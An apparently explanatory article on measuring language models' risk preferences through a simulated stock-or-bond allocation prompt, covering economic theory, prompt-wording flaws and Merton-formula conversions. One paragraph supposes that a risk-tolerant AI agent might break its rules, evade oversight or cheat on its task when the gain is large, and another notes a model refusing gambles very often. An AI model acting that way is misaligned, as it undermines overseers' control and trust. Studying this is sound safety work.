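# Measuring the risk preferences of language models with a simulated investment-allocation task

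## Risk preferences and the investment tasks used to measure them

A risk preference, or risk attitude, is how much expected return an agent will give up to avoid uncertainty, or to take it on. Economists have measured it in people for decades, using questionnaires and small gambles for money. More recently, researchers have asked large language models the same kinds of questions. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave five such tests to 50 models. One, the allocation task, asks a model to divide an imaginary endowment between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond. The model answers with an allocation score from 0 (nothing in the fund) to 10 (everything in the fund). Whether that score measures a risk preference depends on what economists mean by the term, how their tests work with people, and how a model produces the score.

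### Expected value and attitudes to risk

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure $50 and a gamble that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The gamble's expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two options because it cares only about the expected payoff. A risk-averse agent takes the sure $50 and would accept somewhat less to avoid the gamble. A risk-loving (or risk-seeking) agent prefers the gamble and would turn down somewhat more than $50 to keep it.

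An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. It can be lower or higher than the gamble's expected value. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure $40 and a coin flip with an expected value of $50. Her certainty equivalent is $40, and she is risk-averse because she would give up $10 in expected money for certainty. Risk-averse people still accept some gambles, and she would choose the coin flip over a sure $35.

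A certainty equivalent belongs to one gamble. To get a number that carries over to others, economists usually assume that the agent values an amount of money x by the formula

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

and picks the gamble with the highest expected u. (At γ = 1 the natural logarithm takes the formula's place.) Gamma (γ) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At zero the formula is a straight line and the agent is risk-neutral. With a positive gamma each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, and the agent is risk-averse. A negative gamma describes a risk lover. For the coin, and for gamma below 1, the certainty equivalent works out at $100 × 0.5^(1/(1−γ)). That is $50 at γ = 0, about $42 at 0.2, $25 at 0.5, and $63 at −0.5.

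When γ is 1 or more, any chance of ending with nothing is intolerable under the formula, so the coin is worthless. This is absurd if x is only the prize, but much less so if x is everything the agent owns. An estimate of γ therefore depends on what the analyst counts as x. The word "relative" also implies that an agent with a constant γ will make the same choices if every payoff is multiplied by twenty, which can be tested.

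The formula does not distinguish between disliking risk and having no use for a large sum, but *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) does. Either could lead a person to take a small sure sum over a small chance of a large one, so her choice alone doesn't show which is the reason.

### How economists measure risk attitudes in people

The simplest method is to ask people directly. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and asked them, among other things, to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (very willing). That rating is the score. The question involves no gamble, and no formula converts the rating into a gamma.

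Falk and colleagues had 409 German undergraduates make choices for real money and answer a large battery of candidate questions, then kept the questions that best predicted the paid choices. For risk, they kept the self-rating and a series of five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and a 50/50 draw. Each answer determines the next sure amount, so the series narrows in on the respondent's certainty equivalent. The combined measure gives the self-rating a weight of 0.527 and the series of choices a weight of 0.473.

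The Gneezy-Potters task measures risk preferences with a bet rather than a question. The subject receives an endowment, decides how much of it to stake on a risky asset with stated odds, and keeps the rest; the score is the amount staked. Gneezy and Potters introduced the task in 1997 for a different purpose. Their paper, *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, tested whether people who evaluate their returns more often take less risk, and found that they do. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) describes the original design as nine rounds of betting, each with a one-third chance of gaining 250% on the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing all of it. On average, a dollar staked earns about 17 cents. A common later version pays 2.5 times the stake with probability one half and nothing otherwise, for an average gain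 of 25 cents on the dollar.

Because the bet is favourable in both versions, risk-neutral and risk-loving subjects both stake everything, so the task cannot be used to distinguish them.

The prompt should also make clear whether the winnings include the stake. Ouyang and colleagues told their models that they had a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet". If the winnings are paid on top of the returned stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average. If they include the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent should bet nothing.

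In the Eckel-Grossman task, the subject chooses one option from a short menu. Eckel and Grossman (2008), in *Forecasting Risk Attitudes*, offered a sure payoff and four 50/50 gambles, with expected payoff and risk both rising in equal steps from one option to the next. A later version adds a sixth option with the same expected payoff as the fifth but a wider spread, which only a risk lover has reason to pick. The score is the position of the chosen option in the menu. The table lists the six options that Ouyang and colleagues used. Its last column gives the values of gamma at which each option is the best choice, calculated by applying the formula for u to the payoffs.

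| Gamble | Low payoff | High payoff | Expected payoff | Gamma of an agent who prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28 | above 3.46 |
| B | 24 | 36 | 30 | 1.16 to 3.46 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 32 | 0.71 to 1.16 |
| D | 16 | 52 | 34 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 36 | 0 to 0.50 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 36 | below 0 |

Each step on this menu changes the expected payoff by the same amount, but the changes in gamma vary widely from step to step. An average position of 3.5, for example, therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk aversion.

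Price lists take more of the subject's time but give a more precise measure. In the simplest kind, described in IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences*, the subject chooses between a 50% chance of $100 and a sure $10, then between the same gamble and a sure $20, and so on up the list. Her certainty equivalent lies between the last sure amount she rejects and the first she accepts. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, held the prizes fixed and varied the odds. Their safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60, and their risky option pays $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points per row until it reaches 100%.

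The score is the number of safe choices. A risk-neutral subject makes four safe choices and then switches to the risky ones. Six safe choices imply a gamma between 0.41 and 0.68. Nine or ten imply a gamma above 1.37, and Holt and Laury labelled subjects in this group "stay in bed". When these small stakes were paid in cash, about two thirds of subjects made more than four safe choices.

### What people say and what they choose

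Economists call a self-rating a stated preference and a choice with consequences a revealed preference. They tend to trust revealed preferences more, because subjects have to give up expected earnings to look cautious in a paid task but not to describe themselves as cautious.

Holt and Laury's experiment gives this view some support. Multiplying the payoffs by twenty hardly changed subjects' choices when the payoffs were hypothetical, but subjects became much more cautious when they were paid the larger sums in cash. With cash, 81% made more than four safe choices, compared with 56% when the same sums were hypothetical. People evidently did not know, or did not report, how they would act with a few hundred dollars at stake.

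Yet paid choices have not predicted behaviour outside the laboratory better than self-ratings have. In one British survey discussed in the IZA overview, self-ratings and choice tasks all gave similar results when repeated a year later, but no single measure best predicted every kind of real risk-taking. Catherine Eckel, who wrote the overview and co-designed the gamble menu, suggests one reason. Economists use "risk" to mean variance, while most people use it to mean danger, or the chance of a serious loss, which is mostly what they face in daily life.

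Different measures of risk preference agree poorly with one another. Among about 1,000 Canadian adults who did both the Eckel-Grossman and the Holt-Laury task, for similar stakes, the correlation was 0.38. Two noise-free measurements of the same gamma should correlate almost perfectly. Self-ratings do even worse, explaining only about 6% of the variance in paid choices, according to research cited in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013). Crosetto and Filippin suspected that some of the disagreement came from testing the same person repeatedly, since someone who gambles in one task may hedge in the next, so they gave each subject only one paid task. The estimates of risk aversion still varied greatly from task to task. A person's score therefore depends partly on the person and partly on the test, and there is no obvious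 reason why a model's score would be different.

The difference between stating a preference and making a choice is also smaller for a language model. Ouyang and colleagues neither pay the model nor take anything from it in their tests, so allocating an imaginary $100 has no more consequence for it than describing itself would. The allocation has the form of a choice, but by economists' own standard it is hypothetical, like the choices Holt and Laury tested with hypothetical sums.

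### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a short number. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. If the prompt restricts the answer to a number, a single draw may produce the whole answer.

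Suppose that a model, when asked a question about investing, assigns a probability of 60% to "5", 30% to "6" and 10% to "7". Someone who asks once will probably see a 5 but could easily see a 6, and neither is more truly the model's answer. Asking a hundred times, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers have no influence, shows the whole distribution.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 turns 60, 30 and 10% into roughly 78, 20 and 2%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 47, 33 and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "5" every time. Two laboratories that ask the same model the same question at different temperatures can therefore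 report different averages and very different spreads. Ouyang and colleagues kept the default settings, typically between 0.3 and 0.7 for the open models they downloaded, while Mikaelson and colleagues used 1.0.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Mikaelson and colleagues note that users cannot switch this off in several of the leading ones. Chance affects every token of that reasoning. When the model then gives the number, it may assign close to 100% probability to one value, but that value may differ between runs because the reasoning did.

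The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, so that the model gives a high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, the examples are questions paired with good answers, and the adjustment makes answers of that kind more probable. This is part of how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

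HHH fine-tuning uses example answers chosen to be harmless, helpful and honest. A typical example pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal. Although this example has nothing to do with investing, the same parameters produce both the refusal and the investment score, so an adjustment that makes refusals more probable can also shift the score. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does, and in which direction.

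### Why measure the risk attitude of a model

People already ask chat models for financial advice, and companies use them in financial analysis. Ouyang and colleagues warn that if a firm tunes its procedures to one model's attitude to risk, the provider may update the model without notice, and the firm's strategies may not suit the new version. They add that risk attitudes, unlike errors of reasoning, have no right answer. A better model should make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it need not be more or less cautious.

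There may be a right level of risk for a given user, though. When a model acts as a user's agent, booking, buying or negotiating for them, Mikaelson and colleagues count it as misaligned if it takes more or less risk than the user's goals call for. In this setting, the model's own risk preference matters mainly as something to correct for, and the user can do that only if someone has measured it.

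Their other reason is safety. An agent that tolerates risk may break its rules or evade oversight if the possible gain is large enough, and developers would rather discover this tendency in a harmless test than in an incident. The test can reveal it only if its results predict behaviour in dangerous situations. Mikaelson and colleagues say that answers about lotteries are not guaranteed to do so, and they leave open whether their risk profiles predict, for instance, a model's readiness to cheat on its assigned task.

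## The wording of the allocation prompt

The prompt for the allocation task is seven sentences long. Ouyang and colleagues begin by giving the model "an initial endowment of 100 dollars", which it can put into "a risky asset (market index ETF)" and "a risk-free asset (Treasury bond)". A market index ETF (exchange-traded fund) holds the stocks in an index, and its own shares trade on a stock exchange. The fund returns 9.08% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 17.93%. If its returns follow a bell curve, they fall between about −9% and 27% in two years out of three. The bond returns 4.25% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.98%.

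The model is then asked, "How much money would you invest in the risky asset this month?" It has to answer on a scale from 0 ("no investment") to 10 ("all investment") and "reply with only the investment score".

### The procedure

Ouyang and colleagues gave this prompt to each of their 50 models 100 times, as separate questions, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the answers. They kept the default temperature so that the answers would vary somewhat, as people's do. They also repeated the test with endowments 10 and 100 times as large, on the same 0-to-10 scale.

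In the Gneezy-Potters task, a model's refusals were replaced with its average answer, which makes the spread look smaller than it is. Refusals were very rare in the allocation task, even after HHH fine-tuning. Five models with this fine-tuning, asked 500 times each, gave 2,494 usable scores out of 2,500, compared with 2,131 in the Gneezy-Potters task. Newer models may refuse more often. Mikaelson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often in their own gambles, and for a model like that, the average of a few actual answers would replace all the refusals.

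All 100 answers come from the same prompt, so if one phrase in it lowers the score by a point, it does so in every answer, and repeating the prompt won't reveal the effect. Ouyang and colleagues argue that separate questions and fixed model weights keep the answers from depending on context, but the prompt is itself a context.

### The 2024 version

A July 2024 draft by the same authors used a more specific prompt. The model had to divide its money for one month between an ETF tracking the S&P 500 (an index of large US companies) and a 10-year Treasury note. The draft reports the answers as percentages. Only a version of Mistral, a small open model, and four fine-tuned variants of it received this prompt. The 30 models then in the study got a simpler question about a bet that either doubled the stake or lost it.

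Unlike the later version, the draft used four sets of historical figures, covering 2000 to May 2024, the recessions in that period, the remaining months, and 2023. On average, Mistral put 50% into the stock fund with the figures for the whole period, 54% with those for the non-recession months, and 43% with those for the recessions. US share prices fell in those recessions, so the average return in the prompt was presumably negative, and a risk-averse or risk-neutral investor who relied on it would have put nothing in the fund. Mistral lowered its share by only about ten percentage points. The variant fine-tuned on all three kinds of example cut its share more, from 35% with the non-recession figures to 4% with the recession figures.

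A researcher can test whether a model uses the figures in the prompt by trying several sets of them. The December 2025 version of the prompt has only one set and omits the name of the index and the maturity of the bond. However, all 50 models answered it, including the leading commercial models of the time.

### What the wording leaves open

The returns are yearly, but the question is about "this month". The model may interpret the month as the holding period, as specified in 2024, or as the time of purchase, with no date for selling. Under the second interpretation, a model that has learned the common advice to invest in instalments might choose a low number on the assumption that there will be later purchases.

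The length of the holding period also changes how risky the fund looks. If each month's return is independent of the last, the monthly average return is the yearly figure divided by twelve, or about 0.76%, while the monthly standard deviation is the yearly figure divided by the square root of twelve, or 5.2%. If returns follow a bell curve, the fund has about a 31% chance of losing money over a year and a 44% chance over a month. Someone who thinks of risk as the chance of a loss should therefore be more careful over a month. An investor with a constant gamma should choose nearly the same split for both periods, because the expected gain and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) both shrink to a twelfth.

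A model that converts the figures wrongly could make a much larger error. For example, it could easily divide both the return and the standard deviation by twelve, which makes the fund's extra return per unit of variance look twelve times as large as it is.

The prompt calls the bond "risk-free" but gives it a nonzero standard deviation, and a model could rely on either the label or the number. The number itself hardly matters, since the bond's variance is about an eightieth of the fund's. The prompt also omits the bond's maturity, which makes the contradiction harder to resolve, because a three-month bill carries almost no risk of loss, while the price of a 10-year note can fall sharply when interest rates rise.

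The labels may well matter more than the number. The prompt uses the phrase "risky asset" three times, and a model trained on text in which "risk" mostly means danger might react to the word regardless of the figures.

The question asks for an amount of money, but the answer has to be a point on a scale from 0 to 10. A reply of "10" that means ten dollars is therefore recorded as investing everything. The prompt allows "any number between 0 and 10", but its examples are all whole numbers, which leaves some doubt about whether 6.5 (for $65) is acceptable. The label "no investment" at the bottom of the scale is also odd, since a Treasury bond is an investment too. The prompt doesn't require the rest of the money to go into the bond, so a score of 6 could mean $60 in the fund and the other $40 in either the bond or cash.

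The prompt doesn't make clear whose money it is. "You have" suggests that the money belongs to the model, but a chat model owns nothing and normally deals with other people's money. It could answer as an investor or as an adviser to the person typing. A human adviser would first ask about the client's savings and when she will need the money, and an adviser who doesn't know these things has good reason to be careful.

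Mikaelson and colleagues vary who receives the payoffs, assigning them to a human user, another model or the model itself. In general, they find that many of the newest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, are affected surprisingly little by the setting of a gamble and treat it as a set of numbers, while Claude Opus 5 is more sensitive to the setting. Not specifying who receives the payoffs may therefore matter a good deal for some models and hardly at all for others.

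The prompt doesn't specify whether anyone will act on the model's answer. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) avoids this problem in its fund-or-Treasury prompts by stating that the choice is a simulation and that nobody will invest based on the answer. Without such a sentence, a model trained to be careful with financial advice may answer as if it were giving advice.

### Real names and remembered advice

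Articles on personal finance often discuss stock funds and Treasury bonds, and many recommend holding about 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds. A model could therefore give a reasonable answer of 6 without using the figures in the prompt. The scores that Ouyang and colleagues report look compatible with this. The mean score across the 50 models is 5.9, and 32 of the models have a mean between 5 and 7.

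However, the same models gave similar answers when the question mentioned no assets, rating their willingness to take risks at 6.3 on average. The scores near 6 may therefore come from memorized investment advice, a tendency to choose a number slightly above the middle of any such scale, or a real weighing of return against risk. One set of figures isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

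Using real names can still be justified, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted a task that resembled an actual investment decision, and people who ask a chat model where to put their savings will mention funds and bonds. The model's replies to them may draw on investment advice from its training data, so a test that excludes this advice would measure behavior those users never see. But a researcher who wants to measure the model's risk preferences has to separate them from what the model learned about index funds in training.

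In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prioritised control over realism. They asked twelve models to choose an "annual financial portfolio" from two options labelled only A and B. The prompt gave each option's expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer with one letter. Across all questions, returns ranged from 2 to 18% and standard deviations from 10 to 55%. The researchers also presented each pair in reverse order so that they could remove the effect of any general preference for the option listed first.

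All twelve models favoured a portfolio when it had both a higher return and a lower standard deviation, so they can evidently use such figures when the prompt contains little other information. This doesn't show that they use them when the prompt also contains familiar names. Mistral kept 43% in stocks when given recession figures, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

### Answering without reasoning

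The prompt ends with an instruction to give only the score. This makes the answers easy to collect, but it also stops most of the models from working anything out in writing. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately avoided chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because it might alter the models' preferences.

A model's answer after reasoning is at least as natural a measure of its risk preference as its quick answer. An investor who does some arithmetic before choosing still acts on her own preferences, and reasoning need not distort a model's preferences either. If the aim is to predict what a model will do in use, it is better to let it reason as much in the test as it will in use.

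Buchanan and Foster measured the effect of reasoning in four small models. They scored a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

and estimated β, which is higher for more risk-averse models. They also estimated how strongly each model favoured the option listed first. The last two columns of the table convert that estimate into the chance that the model picks the first of two equally good portfolios.

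| Model | β, letter only | β, after reasoning | Picks first option, letter only | Picks first option, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 58% | 24% |

Reasoning made two of the models less risk-averse and two more so. The changes are fairly large. For a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, Llama's penalty for risk falls from 5.0 to 2.7 percentage points of return. Reasoning also made all four models' choices depend at least slightly more on the figures. But it strengthened the effect of the order of the options, and reversed the direction of that effect in Qwen. Varying the order is therefore even more important when researchers allow reasoning.

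*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives a stronger argument for letting the model reason before it answers. With reasoning switched off, models' choices between gambles often hardly depended on the difference in expected value. If a model behaves like this in the allocation task, its score cannot come from weighing return against risk, even if the score is steady. With reasoning switched on and no attempt to influence their emotional state, models typically valued gains almost in proportion to their size, which is close to risk-neutral.

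*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) points the other way, though it addressed a different question. It compared how much five models changed their risky choices when the same problem was reworded, and found no systematic difference between the models that reasoned explicitly and those that did not. In a business-merger scenario, for example, the effect of rewording was +0.08 for both o3, which reasons, and the standard Claude 4, which does not, but −0.24 for the reasoning version of Claude 4. The two versions of Claude 4 therefore differed, even though the reasoning models shared no pattern as a group. This fits the mixed results in the table, where reasoning changed every model's β but in no consistent direction.

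The request for a bare score also affects some models more than others. Ouyang and colleagues tested 50 models, including o1-mini and o1-preview, which OpenAI built to reason before they reply. The instruction shortens these two models' visible answers but does not remove their hidden reasoning. Their mean scores were 5.99 and 6.54, slightly below the 6.91 of GPT-4o mini and the 6.71 of GPT-4o, which answered directly. Reasoning did not move the two models' scores towards 10, the answer that would maximise expected return. Running the same prompt on current models, many of which always reason first, would compare their considered answers with the immediate answers of older models.

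### A cleaner prompt and its price

Most of these faults are easy to remove. A revised prompt could read:

> A user has $100 to invest for exactly one year and has told you nothing else about herself. All of it must go into investment A, investment B or a mixture of the two. Over the year, A has an expected return of 9.08%, with a standard deviation of 17.93%. B returns exactly 4.25%. The case is hypothetical, and nobody will act on your answer. What percentage of the $100 would you put into A? Reply with a whole number from 0 to 100.

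The holding period now matches the returns, B is free of risk, and no money can stay in cash. The question and the answer use the same unit. The prompt names an owner and doesn't mention familiar assets or use the word "risky".

The researcher still needs more than one prompt. They should swap the order of the two investments in half of the trials and use several sets of figures. In one set, A should return less on average than B, say 2%. Any risk-averse or risk-neutral agent should then answer 0, so a model that answers 60 is probably not using the figures. Each version should be run both with a request for the number alone and with a request for written reasoning before the number. Two orders, four sets of figures and two ways of answering make 16 prompts. With 100 repetitions of each prompt for each of 50 models, the researcher needs 80,000 answers, compared with 5,000 for a single prompt.

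The results would also not be comparable with the existing 50 scores. If a model scored 6 on the old prompt and 80% on the new one, any of the changes could be responsible, and the researcher would have to introduce them one at a time to find out which. An added sentence such as "Nobody will act on your answer" might also sway the model. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 31 extra sentences that should make no difference to a real preference, such as a notice that a financial adviser will review the answer, because they suspected that these could sway a model.

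Naming a user as the owner of the money also changes what the test measures. The allocation then shows how careful the model is with a stranger's money, which is probably what most users want to know. A researcher interested in the model's attitude to its own gains would have to name the model as the owner and accept that this ownership is fictional.

The main drawback of the revised prompt is that it is less realistic. Without the familiar names, the task looks like a textbook exercise, and Mikaelson and colleagues find that newer models tend to solve such exercises by maximising expected value. A model that does this will answer 100 whenever A has the higher average return. Several models might therefore give the same answer to the revised prompt but put different shares of a real user's savings into stocks.

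## What the 0-to-10 score says about risk aversion

A score of 6 means that the model put 60% of its imaginary money into the fund. How risk-averse an investor must be to choose 60% depends on the returns on offer, so turning the score into a gamma takes a formula that connects the two. Economists have had one since 1969, when Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson published companion papers on dividing wealth between a risky and a safe asset. For an investor with a constant gamma, Merton's solution is

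share in the risky asset = excess return / (γ × variance)

The excess return is the risky asset's average return minus the safe asset's return, and the variance is of the risky asset's return.

### From a share to a gamma

Merton's proof uses the mathematics of optimal control, but Elm Wealth's *Merton Share Derivations* (2024), a note from an investment firm, gives a shorter route. Suppose an investor puts a share k of her wealth into a fund with excess return μ and standard deviation σ, and the rest into a bond that pays r for certain. Her portfolio has an expected return of r + kμ and a variance of k²σ². If the possible gains and losses are small compared with her wealth, the formula for u given earlier implies that she ranks portfolios approximately by

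r + kμ − ½γk²σ²

The last term is a penalty for risk. Each extra dollar in the fund adds the same amount to her expected return, but adds more to the penalty than the dollar before, because the penalty grows with the square of k. She should stop adding money when the two amounts are equal, at μ = γkσ². Solving for k gives Merton's formula.

In the allocation prompt, the excess return is 9.08% − 4.25% = 4.83%, or 0.0483, and the variance is 0.1793², or 0.03215. The share is therefore 0.0483 / (γ × 0.03215), which is about 1.5/γ. On the 0-to-10 scale, the score is about 15/γ, so γ is about 15 divided by the score.

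| Score | Gamma | Gammas that round to this score | What she would pay to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of her wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 or less | below 1.6 | 0.8% of wealth or less |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 to 2.0 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.3 to 4.3 | 1.9% |
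| 3 | 5.0 | 4.3 to 6.0 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.0 to 10 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 15 | 10 to 30 | 5.8% |
| 0 | no finite value | above 30 | – |

The 50 models' average score of 5.9 corresponds to a gamma of about 2.5, which is a plausible value in finance. In *Portfolios for Long-Term Investors*, Cochrane (2021) recalls that economists spent twenty years fitting portfolios with a gamma of two. But a model that merely repeated the common 60/40 advice would get the same gamma.

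The conversion is approximate. Merton assumed that the investor rebalances continuously and that returns are unpredictable. Elm Wealth calls some of his assumptions unrealistic but considers the formula a good rule of thumb. The lecture notes *CRRA Portfolio Choice with Two Risky Assets* cover the case in which the bond is also risky. If the bond and the fund moved independently, counting both as risky would raise the answer of an investor with a gamma of 3 only from 5.01 to 5.07.

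The meaning of "average return" matters more. The prompt presumably gives the arithmetic mean of the yearly returns, but 9.08% could instead be the fund's compound annual growth rate. *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* explains that the arithmetic mean is higher than this rate by about half the variance. The correction would add about 1.6 percentage points to the fund's return and change 1.5/γ to about 2/γ, so a score of 5 would imply a gamma of 4 rather than 3.

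A score can also be low because the model assumes future returns will be lower than the historical averages in the prompt. If it assumes the fund will beat the bond by 3 percentage points rather than 4.83, a score of 6 implies a gamma of about 1.6 rather than 2.5. One answer cannot separate beliefs about returns from risk aversion, and the same problem arises with human investors. Cochrane lists expected returns first among the quantities that make Merton's theory hard to apply.

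### The rest of the portfolio

Merton's formula gives a share of everything the investor owns, and Cochrane writes that the advice "applies to the whole thing, not one piece of it." For example, a woman with a gamma of 3 and $50,000 in savings wants about half of her wealth in stocks. If all her savings are in bonds and someone gives her another $100, she should put all of it into the fund, which would give her a score of 10. If she already has $30,000 in stocks, she should put none of it there, and her score would be 0 even though her gamma is the same.

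So a score of 5 implies a gamma of 3 only for an investor who has nothing but the $100, or who ignores whatever else she has. A chat model owns nothing, so this reading is more natural for a model than for a person. But if a model's answer assumes a typical saver with a job and a pension, the table above does not apply to it.

Merton's theory has also had almost no impact on how people choose portfolios in practice, according to Cochrane. Institutions typically start with named categories such as debt and equity and decide what percentage to put into each. Training data written by investors would contain far more of these percentages than calculations with gamma.

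Gamma can usefully describe an agent that doesn't know the concept, as long as the agent's choices change as the formula predicts. A model that answers 6 to the original prompt should answer 3 if the fund's average return falls to 6.67%, because that halves the excess return. If instead the fund's standard deviation doubles to 35.86%, the model should answer 1.5, because the variance quadruples. A model need not match these numbers exactly, but if it keeps answering 6, gamma doesn't usefully describe it, even though a researcher could still look up a value for it in the table.

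### Neutrality is at the top of the scale

An investor with a gamma of 1 wants to put 150% of her wealth in the fund. She would have to borrow another $50, which the prompt does not allow, so she answers 10. An investor with a gamma of 0.5 wants 300% and also answers 10. Risk-neutral and risk-loving investors would borrow as much as they could, so they answer 10 too. A score of 10 therefore can't show whether an investor is risk-loving, risk-neutral or moderately risk-averse.

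Many of the gammas that economists measure in the laboratory lie in this range. In Holt and Laury's task, only the "stay in bed" group had gammas above 1.37, so only its members could score below 10 if subjects divided the $100 with the same gammas. On the Eckel-Grossman menu, anyone who chooses one of options C through F has a gamma of at most 1.16 and should answer 10 on the allocation task. The menu can therefore separate a gamma of 0.3 from one of 0.8, which should both get a 10 here, and the allocation task can separate 4 from 8, which both lead to option A on the menu.

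A score of 5 in the allocation task corresponds to a gamma of 3, which is clearly risk-averse, and every other score below 10 also corresponds to some degree of risk aversion. Readers may mistake a 5 for neutral because it lies halfway between the two extremes on the self-rating scale of Falk and colleagues. Models may make the same mistake, since Mistral answered 4.3 on average when told that it was risk-neutral.

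The allocation task does not support Ouyang and colleagues' statement that some of their models "appear risk-neutral or even risk-loving", whatever the other four tests suggest. The highest average among the 50 models is 9.0, for sea-lion-7b-instruct, which implies a gamma of about 1.7. Ouyang and colleagues cite this model and RakutenAI-7B-chat, which always answered 8, as examples of strong risk tolerance. That is fair if it means more tolerant than the other models, but both are risk-averse under Merton's formula.

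Staking everything can reflect different risk preferences, depending on the terms of the bet. In the draft *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), the models could stake any part of $10 on a bet that doubled the stake or lost it with equal chances, so the expected gain was zero. A risk-averse agent should stake nothing, a risk-loving agent should stake everything, and a risk-neutral agent should have no preference. One model, baichuan-vicuna-7b, staked all $10 every time. Ouyang and colleagues called this risk-loving, on the assumption that the model was maximizing expected value without regard to variance. But that assumption describes risk neutrality, and a risk-neutral agent would have had no reason to prefer $10 to any other stake.

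A second prompt, in which the fund and the bond both return 4.25% on average, would remove much of the ambiguity in the allocation task. A risk-averse investor would answer 0 and a risk-seeking investor would answer 10. An investor who answered 10 to the original prompt and 0 to the new one would have a gamma between 0 and 1.5. A risk-neutral investor could give any answer to the new prompt, so a researcher would need to repeat it, perhaps with the fund's average return slightly above the bond's in some trials and slightly below it in others. A risk-neutral investor should answer 10 when the fund's average return is higher and 0 when it is lower.

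### What an average score averages

If a change to a model lowers its score by one point, gamma may rise a little or a lot, depending on the starting score. Gamma rises from 7.5 to 15 when the score falls from 2 to 1, but only from 1.7 to 1.9 when it falls from 9 to 8.

This matters for averages as well. Suppose one model always answers 6, and another answers 3 half of the time and 9 the other half. Both average 6, which converts to a gamma of 2.5. But the second model's answers correspond to gammas of 5.0 and 1.7, which average 3.3. Gamma is proportional to one divided by the score, and that curve bends upwards, so converting the average score always gives a lower gamma than converting each answer and averaging the results, unless all the answers are the same.

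It is unclear whether 2.5 or 3.3 is the right figure for the second model. If the model has a single preference and answers with some error, it might make sense to average out the error before converting to gamma. But if it behaves like a cautious investor in half of its conversations and a bold one in the rest, no single gamma describes it.

The problem largely disappears if one measures risk tolerance, defined as 1/γ, instead of risk aversion. If a model follows Merton's formula, any score below 10 is 15 times its risk tolerance, so a model that scores 8 is twice as tolerant as one that scores 4. These scores can be averaged, and the average is proportional to average tolerance. A score of 10 could mean a tolerance of 0.67 or something much larger, so averages that include tens understate tolerance by an unknown amount.

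Without evidence that a model follows the formula, it is safest to treat the scores as ordinal. A higher score then indicates more willingness to take risk, but the size of the difference between two scores has no fixed meaning. Researchers can still rank models and report medians. To say that one model is 20% more risk-averse than another, they need a stronger assumption, which they should state.

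### A month or a year

An investor with a constant gamma should choose about the same split for a month as for a year, because dividing both the excess return and the variance by twelve leaves the share at 1.5/γ. Elm Wealth uses this to explain why the formula contains the variance and not the standard deviation. The standard deviation shrinks more slowly as the holding period gets shorter, so using it would give a different share for every period.

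Merton and Samuelson's result contradicted the folk wisdom that young people should hold more stocks because time makes stocks less risky. According to The Economist's *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice* (2019), the result holds only if the investor's appetite for risk doesn't change and nobody can predict stock prices. The second condition is doubtful, because Cochrane argues that low prices tend to precede higher returns, which makes stocks safer for long-term investors than their yearly ups and downs suggest. But he notes that this takes decades, so it should make little difference to a choice between a month and a year.

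The holding period matters much more to a loss-averse investor, who minds losing a dollar more than she enjoys gaining one. Suppose she feels each dollar of loss as strongly as two dollars of gain and otherwise cares only about expected money. The bond pays exactly 4.25% a year, and the fund's returns follow a bell curve. As before, the fund loses money in about 31% of years and 44% of months.

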